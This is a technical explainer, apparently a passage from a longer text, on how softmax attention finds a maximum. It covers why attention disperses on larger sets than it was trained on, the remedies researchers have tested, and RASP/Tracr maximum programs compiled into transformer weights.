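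The guarantee that p finds the best token from any starting point holds only when the loss always falls as the payoff rises, the training set contains a single input, and all the losing tokens in that input have equal payoffs. With more inputs or unequal payoffs, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove convergence only if p is initially long enough and points close enough to a suitable direction. The selected token then only needs a higher payoff than its closest rivals, so attention can settle on a good token instead of the best one. When the payoffs are trainable too, their results describe the best solutions available as the limit on weight size increases, but don't show that gradient descent reaches them.

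The Max-of-K models don't meet these conditions. All 8,320 of their weights were trained together on hundreds of thousands of sequences, and the training method shrank the weights slightly at each step. Training stopped after 3,000 steps, with the score rising by 1.236 per number, so the selection remained soft. Still, the max-margin result suggests why the scores rise evenly. Suppose each number has its own key direction and must score at least 1 above every smaller number. The shortest p that achieves this spaces the 64 scores exactly 1 apart. The scores in the trained models also rise roughly linearly, although no theorem covers their training.

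Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023) treats self-attention, where the query comes from the input, as it does in Max-of-K. It identifies three conditions that help gradient descent find the best tokens: these tokens have much higher payoffs than the others, the first step goes in a favourable direction, and the vectors have enough dimensions. *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2024) shows that with a logarithmic loss and further assumptions, the problem becomes convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) gives conditions under which the weight on the best token tends to 1 in every training input.

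Squared error is harder to analyse because a model can sometimes reach zero error with weights of finite size. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) studied a task in which a head must find the earlier token that matches the last one and copy the token after it. They trained only the combined query and key matrix. If the error goes to zero and certain technical conditions hold, the matrix approaches the max-margin direction, while its size grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. In some of their runs, the cosine similarity with that direction reached only 0.8 to 0.95, and they couldn't tell whether those runs were converging slowly or converging to a different direction.

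Attention can also become concentrated when the task doesn't require any selection. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, trained scores and values together towards a single fixed target, which an even average of the values could also have reached. They proved that with a logistic loss, attention still converges to a one-hot vector. All the scores start equal, and attention settles on the token whose initial value points furthest in the useful direction. A token with a larger value gets more attention, which makes the updates to its value larger, so an early lead keeps growing. This happens because the scores and values are trained together, not because of the softmax alone. Sharp attention is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to choose the best alternative. Max-of-K provides better evidence, because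 the number that gets the most attention changes from one sequence to the next and is almost always the largest.

Training can concentrate attention on one token slowly or quickly. In the model of Varre and colleagues, the proven bound on the losing attention weights falls only with the logarithm of training time. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) proves that, with a probability of at least 1/4, a single step of gradient descent on the keys, with all other parameters fixed, can put 99% of attention on one token. That token carries the most recent step of the model's written reasoning.

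### Where the numbers are compared

In the Max-of-K models, the QK circuit computes a number's attention score from only that number, its position and the last number. If the first number is 63 and the second changes from 62 to 5, the score of the 63 stays the same. The attention weight on the 63 changes only because the softmax divides by a sum over all four numbers. The last number can affect the other numbers' scores, but the almost constant column in the QK table shows that it barely does.

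The model learned to give larger numbers higher scores, and the softmax compares those scores. The order of the numbers is stored in the trained weights, since nothing in the architecture makes 63 score higher than 62. The weights implement only a scoring rule and a copying table. None of them subtracts one number's score from another's, so the model has no counterpart to the difference unit of a ReLU network.

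Ablating the attention head would make the output depend only on the last number, which would limit accuracy to about 27%. Accuracy would drop that low even if training had not taught the head to compare numbers, so the ablation would not show whether it had.

A monotone scale that gives larger numbers higher scores is also useful only for picking the largest number. Sharpening the attention moves weight away from the second largest. *InfoFlow* (2026) proves a related limit, that softmax attention can't efficiently retrieve the k-th largest value in a sequence. To output the second-largest number, a network needs to do more than score each number separately and average the results.

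## Attention that must find the maximum in larger sets than it was trained on

An ordinary program that finds a maximum works on a list of any length. The Max-of-K models were trained and tested on only four numbers at a time, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they learned a method that general. Veličković and colleagues ran a stricter test by training a single attention head on small sets and then giving it much larger ones. It was right on 98.6% of sets of 16 items, the largest size in its training, but on only 12.4% of sets of 16,384.

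### The max retrieval task

In the max retrieval task, every item has a priority, which is a random number between 0 and 1, and a class, which is one of ten labels chosen at random. The network must output the class of the item with the highest priority. Priority and class are unrelated, so the network must find the right item to do much better than the 10% accuracy of guessing.

The items form an unordered set. A small feed-forward network turns each item's priority and class into a vector of 128 numbers. One attention head scores these vectors against a query and averages their values. A second feed-forward network turns the average into ten output logits. The query comes from a random number that carries no information about the answer, so an item's score depends on that item and the query, but not on the other items.

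Veličković and colleagues trained the network for 100,000 steps on sets of 5 to 16 items. Its accuracy, averaged over ten training runs, was 94.3% on 64 items, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 22.6% on 4,096. Plots show that the attention weights focus clearly on the top item in sets of 16 and gradually become more equal as the sets grow.

### How softmax weight disperses

Suppose one item leads n − 1 rivals that all tie with each other, and the gap is g. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the leader's exponential gives

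weight of the leader = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−g/T))

The weight depends only on the number of items and the scaled gap, g/T. For example, an idealised Max-of-K head given 63, 62, 62, 62 has four items and a scaled gap of 1.236, so by the formula it puts a weight of 0.53 on the 63. A scaled gap of 7.3 is enough for a weight of 0.99 among 16 items, but not among thousands.

| Items | Leader's weight at a scaled gap of 7.3 | Scaled gap needed for a weight of 0.99 |
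|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 7.3 |
| 256 | 0.85 | 10.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.27 | 12.9 |
| 16,384 | 0.08 | 14.3 |

The figures in the last column are ln(99(n − 1)), so the scaled gap has to grow with the logarithm of the number of items. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, confirmed this log n rule on several attention layers with hand-set weights. Doubling the set adds only 0.69 to the required scaled gap, but a network with fixed weights and a fixed temperature can't increase its scaled gap indefinitely.

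Veličković and colleagues prove this for any scores within a fixed range, whether or not the rivals tie. If every score lies between m and M, no item's exponential is larger than exp(M/T), and the n exponentials add up to at least n·exp(m/T). Therefore

weight of any item ≤ exp((M − m)/T) / n

The same reasoning with m and M exchanged gives a lower bound of exp(−(M − m)/T) / n. Every weight, including the one on the highest score, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The spread, M − m, is the difference between the highest and lowest scores and determines how large a set must be for the weights to disperse.

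Their theorem extends this result to whole transformers. It assumes that the inputs come from a finite vocabulary, that the feed-forward parts are continuous functions, and that attention applies a softmax with a fixed positive temperature to all the items. The scores in every head then stay within a fixed range, regardless of input length. This is because a finite vocabulary fits inside a closed, bounded region, and a continuous function maps such a region to another one. Attention also keeps vectors within a bounded region, since a weighted average lies between the things it averages. The queries and keys are therefore bounded, and so are their dot products. The same argument applies to max retrieval because its priorities lie between 0 and 1, even though they don't come from a finite vocabulary.

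The theorem doesn't cover hard attention, a temperature that falls as the input grows, or attention limited to a window of fixed size. It also doesn't cover scores with no lower limit. For example, ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the item's distance from the query. Nearby items can then keep their weight in an input of any length, but this doesn't help find a maximum that could be anywhere in the input.

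A small attention weight doesn't have to cause a wrong answer, because the final argmax can still select the right answer from a tiny lead in the logits. But Veličković and colleagues show that errors must appear once the set is large enough. If a set has one item of value a and many items of a smaller value b, the head's output approaches what it would be if every item had value b as the set grows. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at some size the two outputs become identical. The network then gives the same answer for both sets, which is wrong for one of them. A slower decline in the weight on a, such as (log n)/n, would only delay this. In a deeper transformer, the residual stream preserves a at its own position, but the position that produces the answer still has to read a through attention.

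### Score spreads in trained language models

How soon dispersion matters in practice depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two open language models from Google, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens as input. In Gemma 2B, it averaged 5.69 across the attention heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. In Gemma 7B, it averaged 5.82 and ranged from 0.09 to 32.74.

The gap can't exceed the spread, so substituting the spread for the gap in the formula for tied rivals gives the most weight a head could place on one token. At a temperature of 1, a head with a spread of 5.69 could put at most about 7% of its weight on one token out of 4,000. A head with a spread of 14.78 could put 99.8% on it, and this maximum would fall to one half only at about 2.6 million tokens. A typical Gemma head therefore can't single out one token in a file of this length, but the sharpest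 heads can. Many heads may have no reason to select a single token, so this isn't necessarily a defect. But attention also dispersed when Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of a list of numbers, with the weights in its first layer becoming more even as the list grew.

A larger spread requires larger weights in the network. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, so its size is at most the product of their lengths. The query and key matrices can stretch a vector by no more than their largest singular values, σ_Q and σ_K. The spread is therefore at most

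2 · σ_Q · σ_K · (length of the query's input vector) · (length of the longest item vector)

Many transformers rescale their vectors to a standard length just before attention, so only the two matrices can increase the spread of the scores. In the max retrieval network, both the spread and this upper bound rose during training, even though the training method penalised large weights.

Veličković and colleagues suggest that the spread stays moderate in practice because errors in the training labels discourage extreme scores and the gradient almost vanishes once attention is sharp. Training a head on sets of 16 therefore does little to produce the wider spread needed for sets of 4,096.

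### Zero temperature and near-equal scores

Switching a trained model to hard attention, by setting the temperature to zero without retraining, would eliminate dispersion, but Veličković and colleagues argue that it can reduce accuracy. The large weights that make attention sharp also encourage overfitting, so on unfamiliar sets the wrong item may get the highest score. Hard attention then excludes the right item, which would still contribute to the output at a positive temperature.

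Mohsenvand tested this by training the same kind of network and running the same weights with the softmax and at zero temperature. On sets of 4,096 items, accuracy was 17.6% with the softmax and still only 36.3% at zero temperature. Mohsenvand's softmax networks did worse than the original ones, by up to 18.5 percentage points at some sizes, so their results are better evidence about the cause of the failure than about how well softmax attention can do.

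The remaining errors come from the scores. Within each class, the score rises with priority, but the class also shifts the score slightly. Across 20 trained networks, these shifts were equivalent to a priority difference of between 0.0019 and 0.0060. With a shift of 0.005, an item with priority 0.995 could outscore an item with priority 0.998 from another class. This hardly matters in a set of 16, where the two highest priorities are on average 1/17, or about 0.059, apart. In a set of 4,096, the average gap is only about 0.00024. Mohsenvand calls this a failure of resolution. Mohsenvand predicted each network's zero-temperature accuracy on 4,096 items from the shifts alone, to within half a percentage point on average.

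Zero temperature works much better when the candidates don't become harder to tell apart as the input grows. Mohsenvand demonstrated this with the card game SET. Cards differ in colour, shape and two other attributes, and three cards make a set if, for every attribute, they all match or all differ. The task is to decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand. An attention layer scores every pair on the table. Each pair either completes a set or doesn't, so adding cards creates more pairs to choose from but doesn't make the differences between them finer.

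Mohsenvand trained six such layers on tables of 8 cards and tested them on tables of 364, which have 66,066 pairs. With the softmax, the layers were right on 72.0% of deals. Multiplying the scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised this to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, and zero temperature gave 99.8%. The scores ranked the pairs correctly on nearly every deal, but the softmax gave too much weight to the wrong pairs. The layers therefore show dispersion with almost no loss of resolution, whereas the max retrieval network has both problems.

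The shrinking gap in max retrieval also makes the log n rule too weak. Suppose an item's score is s times its priority and the temperature is 1. A rival that trails the leader by d in priority gets exp(−s·d) times the leader's weight, which averages about 1/s over all distances between 0 and 1. The rivals' combined weight is therefore about (n − 1)/s times the leader's. If s is 1,000, this ratio is 0.015 for 16 items but 4.1 for 4,096. To keep the ratio constant, s would have to grow in proportion to n. Going from 16 items to 4,096 would require s to be about 270 times as large, while log n only triples.

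### Lower temperatures and sparse attention

Veličković and colleagues tried to reduce dispersion by adjusting the temperature to each input, a method they call adaptive temperature. The head computes its normal softmax weights and measures how spread out they are by their entropy, −Σ w·ln(w). The entropy is 0 when one item has all the weight and ln(n) when all n items have equal weight. A fitted formula converts the entropy into a new temperature, and the head computes the softmax again at that temperature. The formula never raises the temperature and leaves it unchanged if the entropy is 0.5 or less.

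The formula was fitted to sets in which the highest-priority item did not get the highest score, because when it does, the best temperature is zero. Otherwise, in a set of n items, that item gets no weight at zero temperature and close to 1/n at a very high temperature, and the best temperature lies in between. That temperature was found by search for each set, and a curve was fitted to the results. The method therefore balances sharper attention against the risk of discarding the right item.

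Accuracy rose only slightly, from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 22.6% to 24.9% on 4,096, without any change to the trained weights. The fitted formula multiplies scores by at most about 2.4, far less than the estimate above would require. Veličković and colleagues describe the method as ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

Applying the same formula to an already trained Gemma 2B model did not work well on a benchmark of thirty algorithms written out as text. Numbers in this text often span several tokens, so focusing attention on a single token can be wrong. When Veličković and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model with adaptive temperature, it outperformed the ordinary softmax version on nearly all the algorithms.

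A model can also scale the scores according to the input length, a technique also used in formal simulations of hard attention. Scalable-Softmax, or SSMax (Nakanishi, 2025), multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length at a learned rate. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) tested SSMax on max retrieval, where it reached 44.7% on 4,096 items. A softmax with a fixed temperature of 0.0004 reached 43.4%.

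Vasylenko and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a function called entmax, which can give items a weight of exactly zero:

weight of item i = max(0, (α − 1)·sᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ is set so that the weights add up to 1. The parameter α, which is greater than 1, controls how sparse the weights are, and the function approaches the softmax as α falls to 1. If α is 2 and the scores are 3, 2.5 and 1, the threshold is 2.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Adding a thousand more items with a score of 1 doesn't change these weights, because the new items are all below the threshold. With a softmax at temperature 1, the same thousand items would reduce the top item's weight from 0.57 to less than 0.01.

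Entmax can also resist dispersion when no rival is below the threshold. If α is 2 and a leader is ahead of n − 1 tied rivals by a gap g of less than 1, solving for the threshold gives the leader a weight of g + (1 − g)/n. With a gap of 0.5, the leader keeps at least half the weight no matter how many rivals there are. But the guaranteed weight shrinks with the gap, so entmax doesn't solve the problem of near-equal scores.

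Adaptive-Scalable Entmax (ASEntmax), which combines entmax with length scaling, was the most successful version that Vasylenko and colleagues tested. It multiplies the scores by δ + β·(ln n)^γ, where β is learned, before applying entmax. With γ set to 3, it reached 62.7% on 4,096 items. The researchers also tested a softmax that keeps only the two highest scores.

| Method | 16 items | 256 items | 1,024 items | 4,096 items |
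|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.0004 | 99.2% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 43.4% |
| SSMax | 99.4% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 44.7% |
| Softmax over the top two scores | 99.4% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 48.3% |
| Entmax, α = 16 | 99.6% | 95.2% | 82.8% | 53.4% |
| ASEntmax, α = 1.5, γ = 3 | 99.6% | 96.0% | 85.9% | 62.7% |

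The first two rows are averages over ten training runs by Veličković and colleagues. For the other rows, Vasylenko and colleagues report the best model from three random seeds and several learning rates, which probably exaggerates the difference between the two groups of rows.

The effect of γ fits the earlier estimate that scores must grow faster than log n. Between 16 and 4,096 items, (ln n)^γ grows 3-fold if γ is 1, 9-fold if it is 2 and 27-fold if it is 3. Accuracy on 4,096 items was 44.5%, 55.1% and 62.7% respectively. With γ at 4, it dropped to 45.9%, likely because very sharp attention is hard to train. Vasylenko and colleagues note that entmax with a large α can produce one-hot weights and lose its gradient. Plain entmax also got worse when they raised α from 16 to 32.

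All the methods in the table preserve the order of the scores, so if the wrong item scores highest, none of them can give the right item more weight. ASEntmax performed much better on a task that required looking up the values stored with certain keys. After training on sequences of at most 64 tokens, it was right on 95.3% of sequences of about 65,000 tokens, compared with 3.0% for softmax. Unlike in max retrieval, longer sequences don't require finer distinctions in this task, because a key either matches or doesn't.

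The benefit also appeared in language models with 420 million parameters, which Vasylenko and colleagues trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. When they hid a passkey in a text of 16,000 tokens, the ASEntmax model retrieved it 97.4% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the SSMax model and 0.8% for the softmax model.

### Counting the rivals that outrank an item

Mohsenvand addressed the resolution problem by comparing the priorities directly. For each pair of items, the layer computes a bit that is 1 if the second item has a higher priority than the first. A learned test uses this bit and the classes of both items to determine whether the second item is a rival that outranks the first. The layer counts the rivals that outrank each item and selects the item with the lowest count. For priorities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the correct counts are 0, 2 and 1, so the layer should select the item with priority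 0.9.

An item's count is the number of items with a higher priority. The best item has a count of 0 and the runner-up has a count of 1, whether their priorities are 0.9 and 0.7 or 0.9001 and 0.9. The gap between the top two priorities can shrink as the set grows, but the gap between their counts stays at 1 as long as there is no exact tie.

The test outputs exactly 0 or 1, so it has no useful derivative. During training, Mohsenvand used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead, a standard technique called straight-through estimation. In all ten training runs, after training on sets of 5 to 16 items, the layer was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384. Every error occurred in a set whose two highest priorities were equal in the computer's number format.

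Mohsenvand programmed the layer to check whether one priority is higher than another, so training only had to discover that the resulting bit matters and the classes don't. With two values for the bit and ten for each class, the learned rule has just 200 possible inputs, and small sets contain all of them. This is why a rule learned on 16 items works just as well on 16,384. The result shows that a built-in comparison can remain accurate as the set grows, but it isn't evidence that training would produce one. Comparing every item with every other also takes about 268 million comparisons for 16,384 items, while an ordinary attention head with one query computes only 16,384 scores.

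Mohsenvand also trained a soft version of the layer. It receives the same comparison bits, but its test outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a softmax over the resulting counts selects the winner. This version was right on only 42% of sets of 4,096 items. Running the same trained weights at zero temperature, so that each test outputs exactly 0 or 1, raised accuracy to at least 99.96% at every size.

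| Network, tested on 4,096 items | Soft reading | Zero-temperature reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learns a score for each item | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Has built-in comparisons, trained with soft counts | 42% | at least 99.96% |

The soft counts' failure starts in the soft tests, whose average output differs between classes by 0.0012 to 0.0027. Summed over 16 items, these differences amount to no more than 0.04, but over 4,096 items they add up to between 5 and 11, which is more than the difference of 1 between the winner and the runner-up. As in dispersion, many small contributions overwhelm the correct one, but here this happens during counting. Making each test output exactly 0 or 1 removes these contributions. Dispersion in the final softmax can't fully explain the failure, because the range of the counts grows with the set and the dispersion lemma therefore doesn't apply. If the counts were exactly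 0, 1, 2 and so on, the leader would keep a weight of at least 1 − exp(−1/T) in a set of any size.

### What a failure on larger sets reveals

Both networks in the last table fail on 4,096 items with soft attention. Setting the temperature to zero fixes one of them, because it had learned a nearly perfect rule for using its comparison bits. It doesn't fix the other, whose learned scores are too imprecise for large sets. Low accuracy with soft attention therefore doesn't show that a network has failed to learn a reliable way to find the maximum.

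The investigator can also check how often the highest-priority item gets the highest score. If it often doesn't, the scores are at fault, but if it nearly always does, the problem is the function that turns scores into weights. In max retrieval, the scores still rose with priority within each class, so the failure doesn't mean the network memorised its training sets or relied on an unrelated shortcut. The network uses the same mechanism on 16 items and on 4,096, but the mechanism's small errors matter only in the larger set.

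If a network fails on larger sets, then, as normally run, it doesn't carry out an exact procedure for sets of any size. Neither failure nor success shows whether the network contains a learned comparison. The counting layer succeeds with a comparison that its designer supplied. An ordinary attention head, like the one in Max-of-K, compares scores only in the softmax, whether or not its answer is right.

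## Maximum-finding programs compiled into transformers

Mohsenvand's counting layer stays accurate on large sets because it has a built-in step that compares priorities directly. A standard transformer has no such step, but its attention and feed-forward layers can carry out the same procedure with the right weights. Instead of training a transformer to find these weights, researchers can write a short program and use a compiler to translate it into them. They then know how the network makes its choice, so they can use it to test interpretability methods.

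### A maximum program in RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which allows only operations that a transformer could perform. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Elementwise operations, such as adding two variables, work on each position separately, like the feed-forward part of a transformer. Two other operations, which together correspond to an attention head, move information between positions. `select` applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions, and `aggregate` gives each position the average of the values at the positions that passed its test. `selector_width` counts how many positions passed.

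Weiss and colleagues use these operations to sort a list. Each item counts the items smaller than itself, which gives its place in the sorted order, and attention then moves it there. Reversing the comparison and keeping only the item with a count of zero gives a program for the maximum:

```
larger  = select(tokens, tokens, >)
count   = selector_width(larger)
best    = select(count, 0, ==)
maximum = aggregate(best, tokens)
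```

For the input [4, 9, 2, 7], the first two lines produce this table, where 1 means that the number at the top of the column is larger than the number at the start of the row:

| | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **9** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **7** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the 9 has a count of zero, so the last line outputs 9 at every position. Aggregating the positions instead of the numbers gives the argmax, which is 1 because RASP positions start at 0.

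The program has to count because `select` tests one pair at a time and can't compare several scores at once. Weiss and colleagues also describe a theoretical operator, `select_best`, which keeps only the highest-scoring position among those that pass a test. It would find the maximum with a single attention head. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) later introduced RASP-L, a variant in which `aggregate` can take a minimum or maximum as well as an average. The RASP-L library includes functions for the maximum and the argmax.

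### The layers of the compiled network

RASP describes what each layer should do, but not its weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that produces the weights for programs in a subset of RASP. The user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length, so Tracr can list every value that each variable might take. It then translates each operation into a block of weights from a hand-designed library, assigns the blocks to layers, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

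The maximum program needs the same layers as the sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compiled:

| Part | Result for [4, 9, 2, 7] |
|---|---|
| Attention 1 | 1/3, 1, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Feed-forward 1 | counts of 2, 0, 3, 1 |
| Attention 2 | 9 at every position |
| Feed-forward 2 | no change |

The fractions appear because attention computes averages, not counts. Tracr puts a start token at the beginning of every input. In the counting head, each position attends equally to the start token and to every item larger than its own. The value is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else, so if w items are larger, the average is 1/(1 + w). The 4 attends to the start token, the 9 and the 7, which gives 1/3. The feed-forward part then recovers the count from the average x as 1/x − 1, which is 2 for the 4.

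Large counts are hard to tell apart in this form, which matters for sorting a long list. Counts of 999 and 1,000, for example, give averages that differ by only about one in a million. Finding the maximum is easier because the network only has to separate a count of zero from all the others. The average is 1 for a count of zero and at most ½ for any other count, however long the input is. A single unit, ReLU(2x − 1), could therefore mark the winner with a 1 and every other item with a 0.

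### A table of comparisons instead of a rising score

Tracr stores each number as a one-hot vector, which has ten entries if the vocabulary is the digits 0 to 9. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot query on one side and a one-hot key on the other picks out a single entry, so the QK circuit works as a lookup table. In the counting head, that entry is 1 if the key's digit is larger than the query's and 0 otherwise.

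The start token also scores 1 in this head. Tracr then multiplies all the scores by 100, so an item that fails the test gets exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, times the weight of an item that passes. The softmax therefore divides its weight almost exactly equally among the start token and the larger items. The selecting head in the next layer has a similar table for counts, with a 1 for a count of zero.

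A Max-of-K head gives a 7 about the same score whatever the query is, while the compiled counting head gives the 7 a score of 1 when the query is the 4 and 0 when the query is the 9.

If the 9 in [4, 9, 2, 7] becomes a 5, the count for the 7 falls from 1 to 0, whereas its score in Max-of-K would stay the same. Patching the 9 in the compiled network would therefore change the vector at the 7's position before the final attention head makes its selection. The table in the weights compares the numbers in pairs, while the softmax in the counting head does the counting by dividing attention weight equally.

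A table also treats every difference alike. The scores for "9 is larger than 8" and "9 is larger than 1" are both 1, so close values are no harder to separate than distant ones. A table can even store a relation that can't be reduced to one score per option. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so no set of scores always gives the winner the higher score.

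The disadvantage of an exact "larger than" table is its size. For the 64 numbers in Max-of-K, it requires query and key vectors with at least 63 entries, but the vectors in those models have only 32. A score that rises with the number needs just one entry. The table also has to list every possible number in advance, so it can't handle arbitrary real numbers.

### What happens in a tie

For the input [4, 9, 2, 9], the counts of larger elements are 2, 0, 3 and 0, so the selecting head averages the two 9s. This still gives the correct maximum, 9. But the argmax program averages their positions, 1 and 3, and outputs position 2, which holds the smallest number in the list. With one-hot positions the average would be (0, ½, 0, ½), which doesn't represent any single position. Lindner and colleagues therefore allow one-hot values only in heads that never select more than one item.

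The selecting head here behaves like average-hard attention. Leftmost-hard and rightmost-hard attention are both called unique-hard attention, though the names vary between papers. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) note in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of techniques for writing algorithms into transformer weights, that researchers have used "hard attention" for both unique-hard and average-hard attention, and that average-hard attention is also called saturated attention. The counting head in the maximum program needs average-hard attention because it counts by dividing its weight equally. For the argmax, unique-hard attention would suit the selecting head better.

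The program can also break ties. For each item, the sorting program by Weiss and colleagues also counts the equal items that come before it. With the same rule, the counts for [4, 9, 2, 9] are 2, 0, 3 and 1, so the program selects the first 9. Tracr can't compile this rule directly, because the rule uses "or" to join a test on numbers and a test on positions. If a head adds the scores of the two tests, a pair that passes both gets a 2 and a pair that passes only one gets a 1. At a low temperature, the pairs with a score of 2 get nearly all the weight, but "or" requires equal weights for all pairs that pass at least one test. Lindner and colleagues proved that, apart from special cases, a single head can't combine two separately stored tests in this way.

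Their solution for sorting is to add a small multiple of each number's position to that number. To find the first maximum, we can instead subtract a tenth of the position, counting from 0, which turns 4, 9, 2, 9 into 4, 8.9, 1.8, 8.7. The numbers are now all different, and the first 9 has become the largest. But the network needs an extra layer to compute the new numbers and a one-hot entry for every combination of digit and position. With ten digits and four positions, that is 40 entries instead of 10.

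Ties are also a problem in text-generating transformers, where an item can count only the larger items that come before it. For [4, 9, 2, 7], the counts become 0, 0, 2 and 1, because nothing larger comes before the 4 or the 9. The last position would then output 6.5, the average of the 4 and the 9. Every item with a count of zero is at least as large as everything before it, so the last such item is always a maximum. Rightmost-hard attention in the selecting head would therefore fix the program.

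### Imitating hard attention with a softmax

A program that relies on hard attention works in an ordinary transformer only if the softmax can imitate hard attention. Yang and colleagues cite a theorem by Hahn that limits this imitation in softmax transformers whose weights don't depend on the input length, whose position vectors stay within a fixed range, and whose other operations can't magnify small differences without limit. In such a network, replacing one of n tokens changes any output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but replacing one number in a list can change its maximum completely.

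A network that imitates hard attention on inputs of any length therefore has to break one of these conditions. It can lower the temperature as the input grows, use position vectors that grow with the input, or round its intermediate results. It can also use layer normalization, which rescales each vector and can magnify very small differences.

For temperature, Yang and colleagues proved a bound that covers a whole network with average-hard attention. If g is the smallest gap in any of its heads and x is the largest entry in its input vectors (or 1, if that is larger), the multiplier 1/T needs to grow no faster than

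(1/g) · log(n·x/g)

The corresponding requirement for a single attention head includes only the term log n divided by the gap. The extra terms come from errors that pass from one layer to the next. An error in a score has a greater effect at a lower temperature, so a colder layer needs more accurate inputs. The formula's constant factor doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers.

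In the compiled maximum program, the scores come from tables of zeros and ones, so the gaps between them don't shrink as the list grows. The formula therefore reduces to the log n rule that also applies to max retrieval with tied rivals. Tracr's fixed multiplier of 100 is enough for any list a computer could store.

The *Cookbook* gives a more economical recipe for heads that retrieve a 0 or a 1 from a single winning position. For up to N items and a gap of g, Yang and colleagues multiply the scores by ln(8N)/g, which is about 9 for a thousand items and a gap of 1. The retrieved value is then within ¼ of the correct one, and two ReLU units can round it:

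2·ReLU(x − ¼) − 2·ReLU(x − ¾)

This gives exactly 0 for inputs of ¼ or less and exactly 1 for inputs of ¾ or more, so the error doesn't reach the next layer. Limited numerical precision can have a similar effect, because the softmax is identical to average-hard attention if the computer rounds exp(−g/T) to zero.

Unique-hard attention is much harder to imitate when there are ties. In [4, 9, 2, 9], the selecting head gives the items scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1. For leftmost-hard attention over n items, Yang and colleagues subtract j/(2n) from the score of item j, counting from 1, so the scores become −0.125, 0.75, −0.375 and 0.5. The first 9 now leads the second by 0.25. They then multiply the scores by 2cn, where c controls the accuracy. With c = 3, the multiplier is 24, which increases the lead to 6 and gives the first 9 about 99.8% of the weight.

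This multiplier must grow in proportion to n because the penalties of two neighbouring items differ by only 1/(2n). For a thousand items it is 6,000, compared with about 9 when there is a single winner. For text-generating transformers, Yang and colleagues also give a method that selects the rightmost item without knowing the input's final length. It uses a penalty of 1/j and a multiplier of c·n², which is 3 million at the thousandth item.

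### Whether training finds these programs

Compiling a program into a transformer shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to sort lists of up to 100 tokens. Models with the two layers that their sorting program needs reached an average accuracy of 99.8%, but models with only one layer still reached 99.0%. The one-layer models spread their attention fairly evenly over the input. Weiss and colleagues suggest that these models count how often each of the 100 possible tokens appears and work out the sorted list from the counts, which doesn't require comparing the items with each other.

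Weiss and colleagues trained another sorting transformer with an added penalty for attention that differed from the program's. It reached 99.0% accuracy, and its attention patterns closely resembled the program's. Because the program's attention patterns were a training target, the result shows only that gradient descent can reach such a solution.

Zhou and colleagues found indirect evidence that RASP programs are relevant to transformers trained in the ordinary way. They conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP-L program. One such task is finding the most common token in a sequence, which the program does by counting each token's occurrences and taking the argmax of the counts. Models trained on sequences of at most 10 tokens had a median accuracy of 50% on sequences of 60, with 52 possible tokens. Models trained to sort sequences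 of up to 35 or more tokens also did well on sequences of 50. By contrast, models trained to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, which has no short RASP-L program, did no better than chance on sequences only slightly longer than those in training.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained weights resemble compiled ones. A model could generalise as the conjecture predicts while choosing the most common token by some other mechanism.

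### Compiled networks as known-answer tests

Researchers can check an interpretability method's explanation of a compiled network against the program it was compiled from, whereas trained networks usually offer no such check. For the maximum program, a good method should find the pairwise comparisons in the first attention head, the counts after the first feed-forward part, and the selection in the second attention head. Lindner and colleagues report that Conmy and colleagues have successfully used Tracr networks to evaluate a method that automatically finds the components responsible for a behaviour.

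Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a larger transformer to translate the weights back into whole programs. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced the original code exactly in 26% of cases. Its program had the same input-output behaviour as the original in 73% of cases.

The 73% is the less relevant figure for learning how a network chooses, because a program that found the maximum by a different method would also count as correct. But some differences are harmless. In one example, the original took the absolute value of a count, and the decompiler instead wrote a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Counts are never negative, so the two functions give the same result.

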